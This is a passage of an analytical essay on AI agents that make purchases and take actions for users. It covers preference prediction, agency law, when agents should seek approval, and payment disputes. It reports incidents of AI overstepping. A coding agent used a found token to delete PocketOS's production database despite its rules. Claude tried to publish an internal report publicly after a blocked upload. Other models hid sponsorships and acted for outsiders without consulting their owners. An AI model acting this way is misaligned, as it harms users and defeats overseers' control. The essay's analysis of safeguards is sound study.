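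More than 500 answers therefore improved accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points. They helped more with ranking people, such as predicting which of two people would like a product more. But the average correlation between the twins' answers and people's was only about 0.20, where 1 would be perfect. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do better overall.

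Personal data helped much more in *Synthetic Personalities*, which used a long-running German household survey to build twins of 500 people and tested them on 183 further questions. One model's accuracy rose from about 65% without personal data to 76.2% with all of it, and the best twins of any model reached 78.8%. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Only about 4% of the test questions covered attitudes, values and personality, while many covered work, income, housing and migration. Someone's job is a better predictor of their income than of whether they would pay $20 more for a train.

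Much of the excitement about digital twins goes back to Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict the participants' answers to a well-known social survey. Many people remember the 85% figure, but *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that it measures the model's accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers.

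The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives the twins survey answers as well as the interview. The twins matched 72.8% of people's answers, while people matched 79.5% of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the older measure, on which the twins score about 92%, a real improvement. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on that measure without using any information about the individual.

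| Test | Accuracy with personal data | Accuracy with less information | People's own consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toubia and colleagues | 71.7% | 59.2% (random guessing) | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 74.8% | 74.6% (demographics only); 73.4% (nothing about the person) | – |
| *Synthetic Personalities*, one model | 76.2% | 70.6% (demographics only); 65–66% (nothing about the person) | – |
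| Park and colleagues, current version | 72.8% | 60.4% (demographics only); 59.3% (most common answer) | 79.5% |

The figures are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the first three tests gave partial credit for near misses and the last counted only exact matches.

Park and colleagues also had people play economic games for real money, which is closer to what a software delegate does than answering a survey. Predictions of their choices were no more accurate with the interview and survey (average error 0.29) than with demographics alone (0.27). The average error was 0.21 when people's own later choices served as the prediction.

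Ana's delegate has her email rather than a survey or an interview. The closest test is *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, which gave models people's Facebook posts. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and adding more of them did not steadily reduce the error. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so these results may understate what a current model could learn from two years of email.

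Some newer tests involve practical decisions. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about their work and had the workers' twins judge ideas for new AI products. They describe the twins as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", meaning that the twins reproduced the spread of opinion in the group but not the opinions of the particular people they represented. That might be enough for a company choosing a product, but an assistant spending one person's money needs to predict what that person wants.

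*iPrefBench* (2026) tested AI agents on phone tasks that depend partly on what a specific user wants. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the tasks. It completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right. These results suggest that software can often carry out a purchase more reliably than it can judge whether its user wants the purchase.

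### Rare and expensive refusals

Even a model with much better average accuracy can fail in the cases where its user most needs it to work. Suppose a software delegate evaluates 1,000 possible purchases in a year, and its user would approve 970 and refuse 30. A model that predicts approval every time is 97% accurate but misses all 30 refusals. If it also reports 97% confidence every time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because the user would approve 97% of the purchases.

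Suppose the purchases she would approve cost $10 each and the ones she would refuse cost $1,000 each. The delegate spends $9,700 on 970 purchases she would approve and $30,000 on 30 she would refuse. Although 97% of its decisions match her wishes, only 24% of the money is spent as she wishes. These numbers are invented, but people probably do refuse large purchases more often than small ones.

Toubia and colleagues found a real gap of this kind, even though their twins' average performance across 17 tasks was respectable. In one task, they asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who refused, at least nine in ten refusers would still have had a twin that accepted.

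People with unusual preferences are also at more risk of wrong predictions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, predictions were better for people near the middle of a personality scale than for those at the ends. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. A provider that wants to rely on predictions should therefore report what share of refusals its model correctly predicts, separately for expensive decisions and for different kinds of users.

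### Wishes that have changed

A person's past answers also go out of date. Park's participants changed about one survey answer in five within two weeks, although some of the changes were probably due to carelessness. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the study did not follow people for longer, so it can't show how quickly a twin becomes outdated.

Suppose Ana changed jobs last month and her new employer has a strict travel budget. Her delegate's data cover 23 months with her old employer and one month with the new one. A human assistant who knew about the new job would be expected to realize that her old habits might no longer apply. The software may give her older purchases more weight even if it has read the emails about her new job.

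The agents in *iPrefBench* adjusted when an option the user had previously preferred became unavailable, and they asked 2.3 times as many questions. But their results were sensitive to conflicts with the user's past preferences. It is probably easier for software to detect that a train is full than to detect a change in what its user wants.

### Correct predictions that serve the provider

An AI agent can accurately predict what a user wants and still make a disloyal purchase. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. An AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 and buys it at $450, because the company that supplies the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

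A preference model might correctly predict that the user would approve the $450 purchase, because it is within her limit and she doesn't know about the cheaper offer. But approving an option she sees alone doesn't mean she would choose it over the others. A system designed only to get her approval lets the provider pick whichever acceptable option pays it the most.

This already happens with recommendations. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from users. Some promoted payday loans when a company's behind-the-scenes instructions told them to. The models could steer users toward a sponsored product without lying, by leaving out the cheaper one.

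The provider may also profit from knowing how much a user would pay. DeMott describes a lawsuit against Priceline, a travel website that let customers bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. Customers argued that it had breached its duty as their agent. They lost because Priceline was not their agent, since they did not control how it operated. A provider with a good preference model could do something similar without asking for a bid, because the model would estimate the highest price the user would accept.

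Bias in the provider's favor can be unintentional. Peng and colleagues found that twins considered targeted online advertising less intrusive than the people they represented did. A provider that consulted the twins before using people's data for advertising would get more favorable answers than the people themselves would give.

General advance consent can authorize ordinary transactions, but consent to disloyalty has to be specific, so turning on a preference model isn't enough. DeMott compares consent to disloyalty to consent to an intentional tort, which requires "willingness in fact". Even a correct prediction that Ana wouldn't mind a secret commission therefore can't excuse one. If the provider is not her agent, she may have to rely on her contract or consumer law. Lee's "shadow principal" then keeps its influence without owing her an agent's duties.

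### When the user dies or loses capacity

A principal's death ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it, but a preference model's predictions don't get worse when its user dies. They may become more reliable in one respect, because her wishes can no longer change. If the model has data showing that she renewed her opera subscription every year, it can predict with confidence that she would have wanted to renew it again.

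After a user dies, an AI agent has no authority to carry out her wishes for her money, even if it predicts them correctly. DeMott explains that an agency can't continue after the principal dies, because an agent only extends the principal. The user's money now belongs to her estate, and other people have to decide what to do with it. She could have controlled what happened to her property by making a will, but an accurate guess at what she would have put in one doesn't count as a will.

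It is harder to determine whether anyone has notice of the principal's death. A human assistant would normally hear of it, but a software delegate might continue ordering her groceries even after paying the funeral director's invoice. If her family has told the provider, the provider has no excuse for letting the software continue. If the only evidence is a message of condolence in her inbox, it is less clear that anyone has notice. A delegate that stops when its principal hasn't responded for some time would avoid part of this problem.

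A principal's loss of capacity also ends the agent's authority under the Restatement, once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. A person can avoid this by signing a durable power of attorney, which lets someone she has chosen continue to act for her.

When a user has dementia, a model that learned from her old emails predicts what she *used to* want. She may now be happiest with things she would once have refused, and she may be unable to correct the model. Prediction is particularly tempting in this case because she can no longer reliably say what she wants. Someone with a power of attorney, however, can visit her, notice the change and answer to a court for their decisions.

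The model could still be useful to the person who decides for an incapacitated patient. American law often asks that person to consider what the patient would have chosen, and a well-tested model could provide evidence of that. A daughter might learn from it that her mother always valued privacy and would have chosen a single room. But the daughter could choose a shared room if her mother now becomes frightened when alone.

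## When a software delegate should ask its user

A user who tells her software delegate to "buy without asking when you're sure" has given it some authority, but she hasn't said how sure it has to be. A 95% chance that she would approve is probably enough to buy a sandwich but not a sofa. Engineers can deal with this by comparing the burden of asking her with the expected loss from a mistake.

### The cost of asking and the cost of a mistake

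Let p be the probability that the user would approve, L her loss if the delegate goes ahead when she would have refused, and c the cost of asking her, which is mostly the interruption. The delegate should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose p is 95% and a question costs the user about $2 in time and attention. If a wrong purchase would cost her $150, the expected loss from not asking is 0.05 × $150, or $7.50, so the delegate should ask. If a wrong purchase would cost her only $10, the expected loss is $0.50 and the delegate should buy without asking.

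Solving for p gives 1 − c/L, the confidence the delegate needs before it acts alone. If asking costs $2, the threshold is about 98.7% for the $150 loss and 80% for the $10 loss. A delegate with one fixed threshold would ask too often about small purchases or too rarely about large ones.

Thresholds of this kind go back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a Microsoft program called LookOut. It read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

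Horvitz gave every outcome a utility, a score for how good it is for the user, and calculated the expected utility of each option:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Asking is usually less bad than acting when the user doesn't want the action, and less good than acting when she does. Doing nothing is therefore best when p is low, asking when p is in the middle, and acting when p is high.

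If the user answers correctly and at once, the simple cost rule gives the upper of the two thresholds. The lower one depends on V, the benefit to her if she wants the act, because a question is worth asking only if p × V > c. For example, if a purchase would benefit her by $20 and a question costs $2, the delegate shouldn't ask unless there is more than a 10% chance that she'll say yes.

LookOut's thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying when the user is concentrating, so the program should be more certain before opening one. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves. If a user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a while and then withdrew it, so it didn't treat silence as consent.

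But LookOut's mistakes were easy to fix, because the user could correct a wrong appointment before saving it. When software spends money or deletes files, L is much larger and harder to estimate. AI agents may not estimate their users' losses well, since they are not good at estimating even their own running costs. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bai and colleagues in which the same model's usage on the same coding task varied by a factor of up to 30, and leading models consistently underestimated how much they would use.

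The rule can also give the wrong result if the delegate applies it to one act at a time. Suppose the delegate makes 40 small purchases a week, each with an expected loss of $0.50. Asking about every one would cost the user $80 to avoid $20 of losses, so the delegate never asks. But a single question, such as "May I reorder household supplies when they cost less than $10?", would cost her $2, and her answer might cover all 40.

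### What the cost rule misses

A stated spending limit restricts the agent's authority and is not just a cost to weigh. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who tells an agent to spend up to $100 on getting a document delivered by 10 a.m. The postal service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. Both prices are within the limit, so the agent can reasonably choose UPS as the more reliable service. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

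Under the cost rule, the $100 limit only affects the delegate's estimates of p and L. If the delegate is confident enough, or the overspend is small enough, it can exceed the limit without asking, so the user cannot set a binding limit. An engineer could fix this by assigning an enormous L to any breach, but that would be the legal rule in numerical form.

The cost rule also depends on the delegate noticing what is uncertain. Suppose a user says "pay Sam what I owe him", and her brother and her plumber are both called Sam. If the delegate only thinks of the brother, it may put the chance of her approval at 99% and send him the money. The test in agency law is whether the agent *should* have noticed the second reading. The title company that sent Gardenhire's lump sum to his former wife lost on this point, and calculating the chance of approval under its own reading would not have changed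 the result.

The cost rule also differs from agency law on departures from a clear instruction, because a delegate that is certain of the answer never asks, while a human agent with time to ask must do so even when certain.

The cost rule also ignores the value of answers other than yes or no, so it underestimates what a question is worth. If the delegate asks Ana about a $170 ticket, she might reply that a colleague is driving and has a spare seat, but p covers only whether she would approve the ticket.

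The cost rule still has a use. It is close in spirit to DeMott's advice to human agents, which is to ask when two readings are plausible and the difference matters. The rule works best for decisions the user has left open, after the delegate has checked for limits, ambiguities and departures from what she said.

### The $170 fare under both approaches

Ana's preference model gives a 97% chance that she would approve the $170 fare. Whether the software should ask depends on how much she would lose if she disapproved. If she would not have traveled at that fare and the ticket is nonrefundable, she loses the full $170. The expected loss is 0.03 × $170, or $5.10, so the software should ask. If she would have traveled anyway and objects only to the extra $20, the expected loss is 0.03 × $20, or $0.60, so the software should buy the ticket.

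Whether the software should ask also depends on the 97% estimate. If Ana had accepted a higher price only three times, the estimate would be only about 80%. Even the $20 loss would then have an expected cost of $4, and the software should ask.

But Ana is on a plane, and waiting for her answer might cost far more than $2. Suppose the fare has a 40% chance of selling out before she lands, and missing the meeting would cost her $300. The delay matters only if she would have approved, so its expected cost is 0.97 × 0.40 × $300, or about $116. That is much more than $5.10, so the software should buy the ticket at once.

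If $150 was a firm ceiling, these numbers do not matter at common law, and a human assistant should not buy the ticket. If the limit was ambiguous, the rules for human agents give roughly the same result as the calculation.

German law is closer to the cost rule, but if the fare will still be available when Ana lands, it requires the agent to wait for her decision, even if the expected loss from buying is only $0.60.

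The easiest time to ask was when Ana first made the request. She could have answered "What if the only suitable train costs more than $150?" in a few seconds, with no fare at risk.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that is settled early and that the user and the assistant both understand. The scope covers what the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its assumptions, including a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether they are right.

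The assistant must then stay within the scope, and "no exceptions apply", even if going outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the assistant can't finish the job within the scope, it has to tell the user and seek approval. Justice Washington would have recognized this rule, which is stricter than German law because it has no exception for when delay is dangerous. If the scope capped the cost at $150, Ana's delegate could not buy the $170 ticket, even if she were about to miss the meeting.

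OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form with fields for the maximum cost, the latest time and the tools allowed. Other software can then check a proposed purchase against the record without interpreting a conversation. Every scope must also have an expiry time, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. The expiry time would help with delegates that keep working after a user's circumstances have changed.

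Within the scope, the *Model Spec* leaves more to judgment. The assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but it should never pursue goals that the instruction neither states nor logically requires. For example, a user having trouble with a colleague may want advice, but the assistant must not message the colleague to sort things out. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the assistant should lean toward checking before doing anything with serious consequences.

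To avoid trivial questions, the assistant may assume a user wants what "an average, reasonable human being" would want. Unlike the bike-shop assistant with the trade magazine, it uses this general knowledge to interpret a request the user actually made.

Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should prefer actions that it can easily undo. If asked to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back. Choosing a reversible action lowers L, which is often easier than raising p, since a delegate can make a refundable booking without learning more about its user.

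OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the *Model Spec* in August 2026. The main changes listed concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do, so the rules on autonomy have probably changed little.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains how Claude should behave and why, using terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" that people normally apply to each other. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

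Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also has an outside check in its "auto mode", where a separate classifier reviews each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user to approve actions.

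A human agent who has been told no should be careful about looking for another route. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude was still pursuing the task, but a user who wants a file on an internal drive has not indicated that outsiders may read it. A classifier blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do.

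Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the developers want, but finding out what the models do requires measuring their behavior.

### How often agents ask

The largest measurements come from Anthropic's study of autonomy, which covered late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This is encouraging, since complex tasks leave more for the user to decide.

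Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
| --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

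Only the third and fifth rows, which together make up about a quarter of the stops, correspond closely to the legal duties to clear up an ambiguity and to get permission. Stops for the most common reason are more like a good contractor asking a client which of two designs they prefer.

These figures can't show whether the agent asked at the right moments. An agent that asks ten needless questions and then deletes the wrong folder without asking would appear in this data to consult its user often. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong times, and that product features may affect how often it stops.

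Measuring how often agents fail to ask when they should requires a test in which the right answer is known. Chen and colleagues' paired scenarios are such a test. Agents scored poorly on it, and in a real product the same errors would lead to unwanted acts as well as unnecessary questions.

An AI agent may recognize that it should ask its user a question and still not ask it. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which an outsider asked an agent to do something with its owner's files. The agent recognized that it should consult the owner first, but complied without doing so. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. A human agent in the first case could hardly claim to have misread the principal, having already recognized that the decision was the principal's to make.

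Anthropic also has some evidence on how often coding agents overstep in ordinary use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

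These percentages cover only the minority of sessions flagged as suspicious, so they don't measure how common overstepping is overall. Users also chose their own modes, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. Still, serious unrequested harm occurred even in sessions where a person was supposed to approve each step.

### Users who approve without reading

The cost rule assumes that users will think before they answer. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove they were careless. Most of the commands were probably safe, so careful users might also have approved nearly all of them.

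Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working on a test system and had nothing of their own to lose, but that wouldn't explain the decline.

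We can add this to the cost rule. Let q be the probability that the user notices when a proposed act is one she doesn't want. Asking then prevents only a fraction q of the expected loss, so it is worthwhile when

q × (1 − p) × L > c

In the earlier example, the expected loss was $7.50 and a question cost $2. If the user were no more attentive than the testers, asking would save her 0.136 × $7.50, or about $1.02, so the question would no longer be worth its cost.

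This kind of question does little to reduce the expected loss of $7.50, but that is no reason for the delegate to go ahead. It can ask in a way that gets more attention, choose a reversible act, or not make the purchase. Each unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds and also seems to make them less likely to read the next one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* warns that repeatedly confirming trivial actions could train users to confirm everything. It recommends agreeing on a broader scope at the start. Anthropic's data give this some support, because users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may give users more to disagree with, but users who reject that many are at least reading them.

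Automated checks help too, though they also make mistakes. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is an improvement, but notes that it would have let through the remaining 11% of dangerous commands. The classifier also screens only for dangerous acts, so it could easily pass a harmless purchase that the user had forbidden.

Many experienced users have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching for trouble. In the autonomy study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Principals treat agents they have come to trust in a similar way. This approach works as long as someone has time to stop the agent's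 mistakes.

A careless click usually counts as approval in law, because an agent can rely on what the principal's conduct reasonably suggests. Clicking "Approve" suggests assent whether or not the user read the text above the button. Likewise, Mrs. Philipp's two confirmations over the telephone were clear instructions to her bank, even though fraudsters had deceived her.

An agent who knows that the principal hasn't understood has a weaker claim to authority, because what the agent knows about the principal's meaning takes priority over outward signs of consent. Suppose an assistant puts a $900 purchase 60th in a stack of trivial forms, knowing that the boss stopped reading after the tenth. The assistant could hardly believe in good faith that the boss had agreed to spend $900. A provider does something similar if it knows its users approve nearly everything and designs a purchase prompt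 to look like all the others. If the prompt leaves out the price, the user has approved even less.

### A dozen eggs for $31

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* wrote about letting Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, manage parts of his life. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, according to Riedl and Desai.

The rule a human shopper would have broken depends on the errand. Someone asked only to *find* cheap eggs has no authority to buy any, because buying isn't necessary for finding them, and the person who asked may want to compare prices or decide not to buy eggs at all. Buying them would breach the duty to act within actual authority, even if the eggs had cost $4.

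Someone asked to *buy* eggs has authority to pay for them and probably to pay ordinary delivery charges. Riedl and Desai suggest that such an errand also carries an implied instruction to get the items at the best cost. They point out that this instruction is hard to apply after a bird flu outbreak, when the shopper has to weigh a high price against coming home without a staple food. A shopper who sees a total of $31 should realize that the principal probably had a much lower price in mind. The shopper then has a duty to clear up the obvious ambiguity and a duty to pass on facts the principal would want to know. Buying eggs is rarely urgent enough to excuse a shopper who doesn't message the principal first.

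The cost rule would also have prevented the purchase. Suppose an unwanted dozen eggs would waste $25 of the user's money and asking him costs $2. The delegate should then buy without asking only if it estimates at least a 92% chance that he would approve, and it is hard to see what could justify that estimate for $31 eggs. Operator could have applied the rule without a sophisticated theory of authority, by treating the unusual price as a reason to lower its estimate.

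### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The second incident, described in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), did far more damage. It happened in late April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and set out to fix it.

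The agent found a token, which works like a password, for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database, the live data the business ran on. The backups were stored close enough to be lost too. This took about nine seconds, and the agent did not ask anyone for confirmation. PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules, and afterwards the agent wrote a list of the principles it had violated.

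A human contractor who did this would have broken several rules. The contractor's actual authority would have covered work on the test system and whatever steps that work required. Those steps might include getting a credential fixed, but a reasonable person would not think PocketOS had asked the contractor to delete a storage volume with a token from an unrelated file. The deletion also had far more serious consequences than the task itself, which is a reason to doubt that even a broad grant of authority would cover it.

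By breaking the company's written rules, the contractor would also have breached the duty to obey lawful instructions, which Cheong and colleagues trace to section 8.09 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Deleting a volume without finding out what it held would breach the duty of care in section 8.08. The contractor should also have told PocketOS about the credential problem, which would probably have prevented everything that followed. There was no emergency, so the test work could have waited until somebody answered. The speed of the deletion does not excuse failing to ask first.

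The token doesn't help the contractor either. Brinsa distinguishes an agent's instructions from its access, and notes that access usually determines how much damage is possible. Agency law similarly distinguishes the right to bind a principal from the power to do so. An employee who finds the key to the boss's safe in a drawer has the power to open it, but finding the key doesn't give the employee the right to.

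The cost rule could have failed badly here. If an agent assumes that a volume holds only test data, it might put the loss from a wrong deletion at $50 and its confidence at 99%. The expected loss is then $0.50, and it deletes the volume without asking. If it instead allows a 1% chance that the volume holds live data worth $500,000, that possibility alone adds $5,000 to the expected loss. An agent's estimate of L therefore has to include the chance that something it hasn't checked is wrong, and the agents most likely to cause a disaster are those that don't realize there is anything to check.

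For that reason, PocketOS needed a safeguard that didn't depend on the agent's estimate. The cloud platform accepted the deletion without a second step. It could have delayed the deletion for a day, or sent a named person at the company a separate request that identified the volume as holding the production database. Someone who gets one such message a year is much more likely to read it than someone who has approved 50 prompts that afternoon.

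## Approving what software has already done

Ana lands, sees that her software delegate has bought the $170 ticket, and takes the train. If a human assistant had bought the ticket, she would have ratified the purchase by using it when she knew the price, but there may be nothing to ratify when software makes the purchase.

Section 4.03 covers only acts by someone who was, or claimed to be, the principal's agent, and a program is not a person in law. Two American law firms still expect ratification to apply to AI agents. Venable warns companies in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* that an AI agent's unauthorized acts may bind them if they later accept those acts or leave them unchallenged. Frankfurt Kurnit expects the same result when someone knowingly accepts the benefits. Neither firm explains how a program's acts could fall within section 4.03, and Venable notes that US courts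 have not directly decided how agency doctrines apply to AI.

Courts can usually reach the same result without ratification. If the law attributes the software's purchase to Ana, the ticket was hers from the start, and she is only using it when she boards the train. If it does not, she can still make a new contract with the seller by agreeing to the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call fresh assent.

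Fresh assent takes effect only when the principal gives it, while ratification relates back to the original act. Suppose software that Ana set up only to sort her email reserves a hotel room at $120, and the hotel cancels the reservation before she sees it. If the booking was not her act, fresh assent comes too late because the hotel is no longer offering the room. Ratification would also come too late in the United States, where the other side can withdraw before the principal ratifies, but under the English rule in *Bolton Partners* it might still bind the hotel to the booking at $120.

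Ratification fits if the provider has agreed to act as Ana's agent. Otherwise, her approval matters less to the seller than it would with a human assistant. It can still affect whether she may return the purchase, what she can claim from the provider, and what the software may do next time. Ratification's knowledge requirement is useful for all three questions, since a user who doesn't know what the software did can hardly have approved it.

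### What users know when they seem to approve

Using what the software bought is the clearest sign of approval, but only if the user knows what it cost. Suppose a delegate orders a dozen eggs for $31, as Operator did, and the user makes an omelet before looking at the receipt. He has approved of having eggs, but not of paying $31 for them. If he reads the receipt and cooks the rest the next day, he may be accepting the price or only avoiding waste, since shops rarely take back an opened carton.

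Ignoring a notification is much weaker evidence of approval. A phone's record that a message arrived doesn't show that anyone read it, and a user who did read it knows only what was in it. Suppose Ana opens a message at noon stating that her train cost $170, that her limit was $150, and that she can cancel for a full refund until six. She plausibly knows enough to approve the purchase, and if she does nothing, her silence is evidence of approval because she could easily have objected. If the message had left out the price, she would not have known enough.

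A daily summary is harder to assess. Suppose it shows "312 tasks completed, $1,240 spent" above a long list that includes a new subscription at $15 a month, and the user taps "Looks good." Reading the list at five seconds an item would have taken her 26 minutes. The provider could compare her to the buyer of the uninspected chandelier, who knew that facts were missing and accepted the risk. That argument works for routine purchases, because she knows roughly what she is approving, but it is weak for the subscription, because a summary is supposed to bring unusual items to her attention.

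An undo window can come before or after the delegate acts. If the delegate holds an email for ten minutes before sending it, it is in effect asking its principal for permission, with a deadline. If it has already bought something that she can return within 24 hours, letting that period pass shows approval only if she knew about both the purchase and the deadline. But if she had told it beforehand, "Buy things I can return, and I'll send back what I don't want," it already had her permission to buy, and when the period ends she only loses the chance to return the item.

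The approval must also cover the whole transaction. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, gives the example of an AI agent told to reorder an office's printer toner. The usual toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from an unfamiliar seller and pays extra for overnight delivery. An office manager who knows all this and installs the toner can't refuse to pay for the delivery. If the order also included a monthly subscription that the manager didn't know about, installing the toner would not ratify the order, although attribution might still bind the office. The items in a daily summary are usually separate transactions, so a user can keep the toner and cancel a taxi.

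### Undoing an error under UETA

Section 10 of UETA, the uniform state law on electronic contracts, lets an individual cancel the effect of certain mistakes. Suppose Ana wants one ticket but orders 11 by mistake through the railway's automated system. Arizona's version of section 10, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets her cancel the order if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the railway that she didn't mean to order 11 tickets, and take reasonable steps to return them. She must not have used or benefited from them. The railway's terms can't take this right away.

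The section covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. If Ana's own delegate orders 11 tickets by mistake, she could argue that the error is hers because the law treats the delegate's acts as hers. But the section distinguishes individuals from electronic agents, so a court might limit it to mistakes people make themselves. Vermont's version, in Justia's *2019 Vermont Statutes* (2019), also covers errors "on the part of the individual," which makes her argument slightly stronger.

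Even if Ana won that argument, section 10 would seldom help her. Many sellers show a confirmation page before taking an order, and a seller can argue that this page gave the software an opportunity to correct the error. The $170 ticket is harder still, because the software ordered exactly what it had decided to order, and Ana then used the ticket. Where section 10 doesn't apply, she has to rely on her contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

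### Disputing the payment

A user who can't undo the purchase may ask her bank to reverse the payment. Regulation E contains the main US rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the regulation caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers at $50 if she reports them within two days of discovering them, and at $500 if she reports them later but within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized.

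But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave her card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rules, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave them. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" for such transfers.

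Ana would probably lose even if she argued that software isn't a "person" to whom she gave her login. The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organization, in the official text published by GPO (2023), so she could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a program. However, an unauthorized transfer must itself come from "a person other than the consumer." If the software is her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the provider made it, she gave the provider her login, so the exclusion would apply.

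*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, considers the dispute between user and bank largely settled in the bank's favor. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) is less sure, and warns banks that they may unwittingly underwrite AI agents' mistakes, because the errors they must correct include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. "Incorrect" more naturally describes a transfer of the wrong amount than an unwise order that the bank carried out correctly. The CFPB has not settled the matter. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

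Regulation Z also caps liability for unauthorized credit card use at $50, unless whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an AI agent that goes too far. Separately, a credit cardholder can dispute goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. An office that rejects the substitute toner might succeed on that ground, but Ana would not, because the railway supplied the journey her software ordered.

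| Payment | Can the user reverse it because the software exceeded her instructions? | Who probably bears the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer account | Probably not, if she gave the software or its provider access | The user |
| Consumer credit card | Perhaps, if she did not accept the goods or they were not as agreed | The seller, if the dispute succeeds |
| Wire transfer or business payment order | Generally not, if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The user |

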